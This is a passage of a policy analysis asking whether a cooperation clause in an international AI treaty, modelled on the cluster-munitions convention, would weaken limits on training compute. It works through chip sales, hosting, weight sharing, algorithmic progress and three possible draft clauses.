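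The outcome contains no prohibitions, so it has no ban on assistance and no rule on joint operations. A future protocol to the same convention might not ban assistance either, judging by an existing one. The first article of that protocol, which Scher and colleagues quote, forbids parties to use blinding laser weapons or transfer them to anyone, but does not forbid them to help an ally that uses its own.

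Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to seek them elsewhere. If they do so without the United States, its allies will have the same reason to ask for a cooperation clause as they had in Dublin. Their officers might also find the limits of such a clause harder to observe than with cluster munitions, since the same drone may be able to attack with or without a human decision.

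### The Manchester Compact

Britain proposed a broader political agreement on 30 November 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sets out four aims:

- Humans can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
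- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The announcement does not mention countries that decline to take part. It proposes no limit on computing power, no restriction on chip sales and no ban on helping others develop dangerous systems. Britain offers other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

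The lack of terms for non-members would matter more if the compact came to include controls on chips. The United States and China belong to the G20, but Taiwan does not, and the Netherlands is represented only through the European Union. An agreement among G20 members to control chips would therefore need terms for at least one of the places where the world's most advanced chips are made.

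## Would a cooperation clause weaken limits on AI compute or capabilities?

A cooperation clause would do little direct harm to a limit on AI training if it only let parties use an ally's existing AI systems in joint operations. It could undo the limit if it also covered chips, data centres, trained models or joint research, because these can help an ally build a system that the parties have promised not to build. These judgements are inferences from the weapons treaties, since no AI agreement and none of the main proposals has a cooperation clause. The figures on computing needs and the evidence that copied models cannot be recalled come from AI research.

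Suppose an agreement bars its parties from training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, and a non-party ally of one of them wants to conduct one. This example limit is a hundred times looser than the one in MIRI's draft. How much a cooperation clause would weaken the agreement's limit depends on what the party does for its ally.

### Selling chips and hosting a training run

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second. Chips in a large training run rarely reach their full speed, so assume that they manage half of it, a rate that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. A non-party with 1,000 H100s would then need

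10^26 ÷ (1,000 × 0.5 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 2.0 × 10^8 seconds

or about 6.4 years. If a party sold it 9,000 more chips, the run would take less than eight months. If a party hosted the run on 100,000 chips, it would take about 23 days. Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic, which doubles the speed and would halve all these times.

Hosting on that scale is realistic. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

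Selling chips resembles transferring weapons, which Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions does not authorise even in joint operations. But unlike a cluster bomb, which has one purpose, a chip can run either a hospital's software or a banned training run. In that respect, chips are more like the chemicals that parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention may sell only under conditions. The seller also loses control over how the buyer uses the chips, so the harm from a sale is limited mainly by their short working life.

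Hosting gives the ally more computing power than most sales would, but the host keeps control of the chips and can stop the run. Whether a clause permitted hosting would depend on its wording, and the word "itself" could cause the same dispute as in Article 21(4). If an AI clause said only that a party may not itself train a model above the limit, a government could argue that the ally was doing the training and the party was just renting out a building. MIRI's draft avoids this by making each party responsible for training by anyone within its jurisdiction.

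A party could still host much of an ally's other work without weakening the limit. Running an existing translation model or training a small one would add nothing that the agreement restricts.

### Sharing weights and research

A model's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training. An ally that receives them from a party can skip the training run. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Sharing weights could therefore help even a country with hardly any chips.

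The recipient could also adapt the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that further training for a particular task typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is less than 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could complete in about 23 days. The recipient might also use the model's answers to train a smaller one (distillation). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it was distilled from, for about 3% of the training computation.

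Transferring a model's weights to an ally would make no difference if anyone could already download them. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that developers had trained above MIRI's limit by mid-2025, many with openly released weights.

The ally can also give the party the weights of a model that the party could not lawfully have trained. Article 21(4) addresses the equivalent problem for cluster munitions by specifying that a party is not authorised to "otherwise acquire" them. An AI agreement that limited only training would need similar wording to prevent parties from leaving banned training runs to an ally and sharing the results.

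Joint research can increase a country's AI capabilities as much as more chips can. If researchers find a method that cuts the computation needed for a given result by a factor of ten, a country with 1,000 chips can do what used to take 10,000. The method also helps every other country that learns it, whereas a shipment of chips helps one buyer.

The subject of the research matters more than the ally's status. A joint project on medical diagnosis would not help train a more powerful general model, and MIRI's draft leaves such work unrestricted. Testing an ally's model for dangerous behaviour might reduce the risk it poses. A clause could protect both kinds of work and still exclude research on training methods and chip design.

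### Using an ally's finished system

An officer serving in an ally's headquarters might read intelligence summaries written by a model that the ally trained with more compute than the limit allows. This is the closest AI equivalent to taking part in a joint operation with an ally that owns cluster munitions. The officer's work doesn't make the training run any larger, because the run is already over.

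A party that uses an ally's AI system could still contribute indirectly to the ally's next training run. It might pay for access, or give the ally operational data that improves the model. If its armed forces come to depend on the system, its government may also be less willing to criticise the ally for building it. There is no evidence yet on how large these effects would be. A clause could forbid the party to provide training data while still letting its officers use the system.

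The officer would probably need no clause under a limit on training. But if a limit on capabilities also covered possession and use, as in Miotti's proposed treaty, reading the summaries could itself be a breach. A clause allowing this would excuse the party's own use of the restricted item, which Article 21 never does for cluster munitions.

Use is also hard to separate from development when the system can do AI research. Officers who ask an ally's model to plan supply routes are only using it, but engineers from both countries who ask it to improve the ally's training methods are doing joint research. For this reason, Barnett counts models that could substantially speed up AI research as catastrophically dangerous, even if they could do no direct harm themselves. A clause on joint operations should therefore exclude using an ally's system to develop AI.

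Using finished systems is likely to become the most common form of cooperation, because it is quickly getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on standard tests has fallen 13-fold a year. At the start of 2025, a model that could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for 0.04 cents per question. An ally could offer its partners systems of that quality at almost no cost to itself.

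### What a party cannot take back

Governments can count and destroy cluster munitions. A country can lose control of weapons it exports, as Britain did with its BL755 cluster bombs, but each one Saudi Arabia dropped reduced the Saudi stockpile by one.

A model can be copied any number of times. Barnett reports that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and that normal training leaves copies on many chips. A government that deleted all its copies could not prove to others that none remained, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Training methods are even harder to take back, since the people who learned them will remember them.

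If an ally abused the cooperation, a party could stop hosting the ally's work, cut off access to rented chips, or withdraw its officers from a joint headquarters. Chips it had sold would eventually wear out. But it could not take back weights or methods it had shared, and those would not wear out. A clause that allowed cooperation for a trial period, or let parties suspend it after a violation, would therefore provide some protection against abuse of hosting and joint operations, but almost none against abuse of shared weights and research.

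### Limits that weaken each year

A fixed limit in FLOP weakens as training methods improve, whereas a cluster bomb in 2026 is much the same weapon that states banned in 2008. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the researcher Sara Hooker's criticism that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

The computation needed for a given capability falls each year, but estimates of how quickly vary widely. Barnett gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The highest figure, 60-fold, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which compared the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025. Another way of combining the same data gave 16-fold.

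The table applies these rates to the non-party with 1,000 H100s, which at first would need 6.4 years to complete the example run.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time to train an equally capable model two years later | Time for the need to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8.5 months | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 23 days | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 16 hours | About 13 months |

At the middle rate, two years of progress would help the non-party as much as borrowing 100,000 chips. After those two years, a clause that let parties help with any training run below 10^24 FLOP would cover models as capable as those that required 10^26 FLOP at the start.

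These figures probably exaggerate what a poorly equipped country could achieve alone, because they reflect research by the whole field. Ho also notes that some improvements save far more computation in large runs than in small ones. In one set of experiments, the gain from replacing an older design with a modern one rose from about 6-fold to 26-fold as the runs grew 30 times larger. A country limited to small runs would get less from the same improvement. And much of the measured progress may come from better training data, which a country without the leading companies' budgets might find hard to obtain.

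The 13-fold yearly fall that Roodman and Bye measured is in the cost of using models, not training them, and some of it may reflect price competition. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, but attributed only about 3-fold of this to more efficient algorithms. Cheaper use does not by itself make training easier, but it lets a non-party do more with any model it receives.

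An agreement could partly solve the problem by tying the clause to whatever limit is currently in force. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, and the change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council extends it. If a cooperation clause set its own fixed threshold, parties could keep helping an ally with runs that a lowered treaty threshold barred them from carrying out themselves.

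### If one dangerous system is enough

The break-even calculation for cluster munitions assumes that harm adds up, so that wider membership can make up for some help to an ally. Scher and colleagues reject this kind of reckoning for superintelligence, which they say "cannot be allowed to happen even once". Applied to a cooperation clause, their argument has four steps:

1. One uncontrolled superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone.
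2. Help from a party could let a holdout succeed where it would otherwise have failed.
3. Other countries' restraint would not reduce the damage once the system existed.
4. A clause that brings in many members but lets them help the holdout can therefore leave everyone worse off.

They compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons, yet people generally credit the treaty with limiting the number of nuclear-armed states. In their view, one such failure would mean that a superintelligence agreement had failed completely.

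The fourth step needs a qualification. Imagine that a holdout has a 2% chance of building the system alone and a 10% chance with a party's help. Ten small countries will join only if there is a clause, and each has a 0.1% chance of building the system if it stays outside. Assume also that members never build it and that the chances are independent. Without the clause, the total risk is

1 − (0.98 × 0.999^10) ≈ 3%

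With the clause, the risk is 10%. The clause would have to bring in about 85 such countries to make up for the help given to one holdout. But if it instead brought in a single large country with a 15% chance of building the system itself, the risk without the clause would be about 17%, and accepting the clause would be the better choice. Wider membership can offset help to a holdout, but only if the new members could plausibly have built the system themselves.

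One way to challenge the premise is to deny that a holdout with borrowed chips would get anywhere near superintelligence. The fear is often that AI systems will start improving themselves, with each improvement speeding up the next. Ho explains that this depends on how much progress each increase in research effort brings, and that existing estimates fall both above and below the level needed for the process to accelerate. If better methods bring gains only with ever larger training runs, a shortage of chips would slow the process down. In a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell adds that the difficulty of dividing up and recombining work might hold back even millions of automated researchers.

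Doubters can also argue that the first dangerous AI system would not be decisive. Societies have usually coped with dangerous technologies by building defences, and other countries would have their own AI systems to help. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may be cheap and too hard to defend against. They also expect attackers to gain an advantage before defenders have fixed their weaknesses.

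Neither side can settle this with present evidence. Ho thinks automated researchers might overcome the shortage of computing power, and calls the net effect unclear. The argument from defence is weaker under an agreement, because the parties would be holding back their own systems while the holdout moved ahead. One danger of incomplete membership that MIRI lists is a non-party model more capable than any the parties have. On the other side, Scher and colleagues call it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one technology will prove too hard to defend against, but give no supporting estimate. A government does not have to be certain of this to refuse a broad clause, since even a modest chance of an irreversible disaster would outweigh most of the benefits of cooperation.

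Many other harms from AI add up across countries. Scher and colleagues list rapid job losses, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and wars among the dangers that humanity could probably survive. If an agreement aimed to reduce cyberattacks, each country that restrained its developers would help, and some assistance to a non-party might be acceptable in exchange for more members. The break-even calculation would apply again. An engineered pandemic falls in between, because a single release could kill millions even if most countries kept their systems under control.

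### Which countries are outside

An agreement led by the United States and China would face mostly weak holdouts. Barnett thinks each country could bring in its allies, and MIRI says most countries with many advanced chips depend on one or both of them for trade. Few members would rely on a holdout for their defence, so a cooperation clause would attract few more members. But it could do great harm, because a country with 1,000 chips gains far more from a party's help than one with a million. Any special terms for Taiwan could require inspections without permitting help with banned training.

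A coalition of middle powers would be in the opposite position if the United States stayed outside. Barnett reports that most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres. The largest data centre, in Memphis, could in principle complete the example run in about a day and a half, so an offer by Canada or Norway to host the run would add little. The coalition could help most with the supply of chips, including Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory. A broad clause would let members keep supplying these while claiming to restrain the United States.

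The same coalition would have the strongest reason to want a clause, because its members might depend on American forces that used AI above the limit in every joint headquarters. The United States suspended its security guarantee to New Zealand over a much smaller matter, after New Zealand turned away an American destroyer. Without some protection for joint operations, many American allies would probably stay out of the treaty, though this is an inference from Dublin and from the nuclear ban, where the evidence is mixed.

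If China were the only country outside the agreement, American allies would hardly need a cooperation clause, but countries with close military ties to China might ask for one. Barnett also warns that the world may become more multipolar, with fewer countries clearly on either side. More governments would then have partners both inside and outside the agreement, and demand for exceptions would grow.

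### Three drafts of a clause

Negotiators could write at least three kinds of clause:

- Broad permission. Notwithstanding the limits on AI, a party may engage in military and technical cooperation with non-parties that might exceed them.
- Permission with listed exclusions. A party may take part in joint operations with such non-parties and use their AI systems there. It may not supply chips or chipmaking equipment, host a run above the limit, exchange the weights of a model trained above it, or do joint research on training methods.
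- Permission only under monitoring. A party may cooperate on AI with such non-parties only on chips that the agreement's inspectors monitor, and only for uses that the inspectors have approved.

The table shows how each draft would treat the five forms of cooperation.

| Form of cooperation | Broad permission | Listed exclusions | Only under monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling chips | Arguably allowed | Forbidden | Allowed if the buyer accepts inspectors |
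| Hosting a run above the limit | Arguably allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden, though inspectors could approve smaller runs |
| Sharing weights | Arguably allowed | Forbidden above the limit | Remote use allowed, but no copies outside monitored chips |
| Joint research on training methods | Arguably allowed | Forbidden | Hard to monitor, so a separate ban is needed |
| Using an ally's finished system in joint operations | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed only if the system runs on monitored chips |

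Under the broad draft, governments would repeat the Article 21 dispute about whether "notwithstanding" excused deliberate help, but with more at stake. A party might already have shared the weights or methods before governments settled the question. The draft's one advantage is that it might attract the most allies, but negotiators of the cluster munition treaty never tested whether a narrower text would have attracted almost as many.

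Listed exclusions give officers and companies a clearer rule, but governments may treat everything missing from the list as permitted, as Canada does with Article 21(4). The drafters could prevent this by adding that the list only gives examples and that the clause never permits knowing help with a run above the limit. They would also have to update the list, because one written today will miss some future technique, just as one written in 2020 would probably have left out distillation.

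The monitored draft resembles MIRI's willingness to let outsiders rent monitored chips and the Montreal Protocol's exception for non-parties that complied with its controls. The arrangement works best for computing power, because the host can see how customers use its chips and cut them off, and worst for research, which is harder to monitor because much of it takes place in conversations and on paper.

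Verification would also be hard in a joint headquarters, because an ally that had refused to join the agreement would be unlikely to let foreign inspectors examine the computers that run its military operations. MIRI's draft offers lighter inspections at sensitive sites, but only for parties. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, but both had joined the treaties that required them. The tools for monitoring chips are also immature, and Barnett says they must advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations to withstand attacks by governments.

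The best clause would probably combine the last two drafts. Parties could use an ally's finished systems in joint operations, except to develop AI, and could host the ally's other computing work on monitored chips. They could not supply unmonitored chips, chipmaking equipment, restricted weights or training methods. If the ally outside the agreement were the coalition's own protector, this clause would remove the most immediate conflict with the alliance while keeping control of the supplies that give the coalition its influence. An agreement led by the United States and China would probably not need to permit joint operations.

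Outsiders would still find it hard to check what officers did with an ally's systems, just as it is hard to check help given under Article 21. The agreement could make this easier by requiring each party to tell the others which non-party systems its forces use and for what kinds of tasks. Governments would resist giving operational details, but they could report that a system is used for translation or logistics without revealing where or when.
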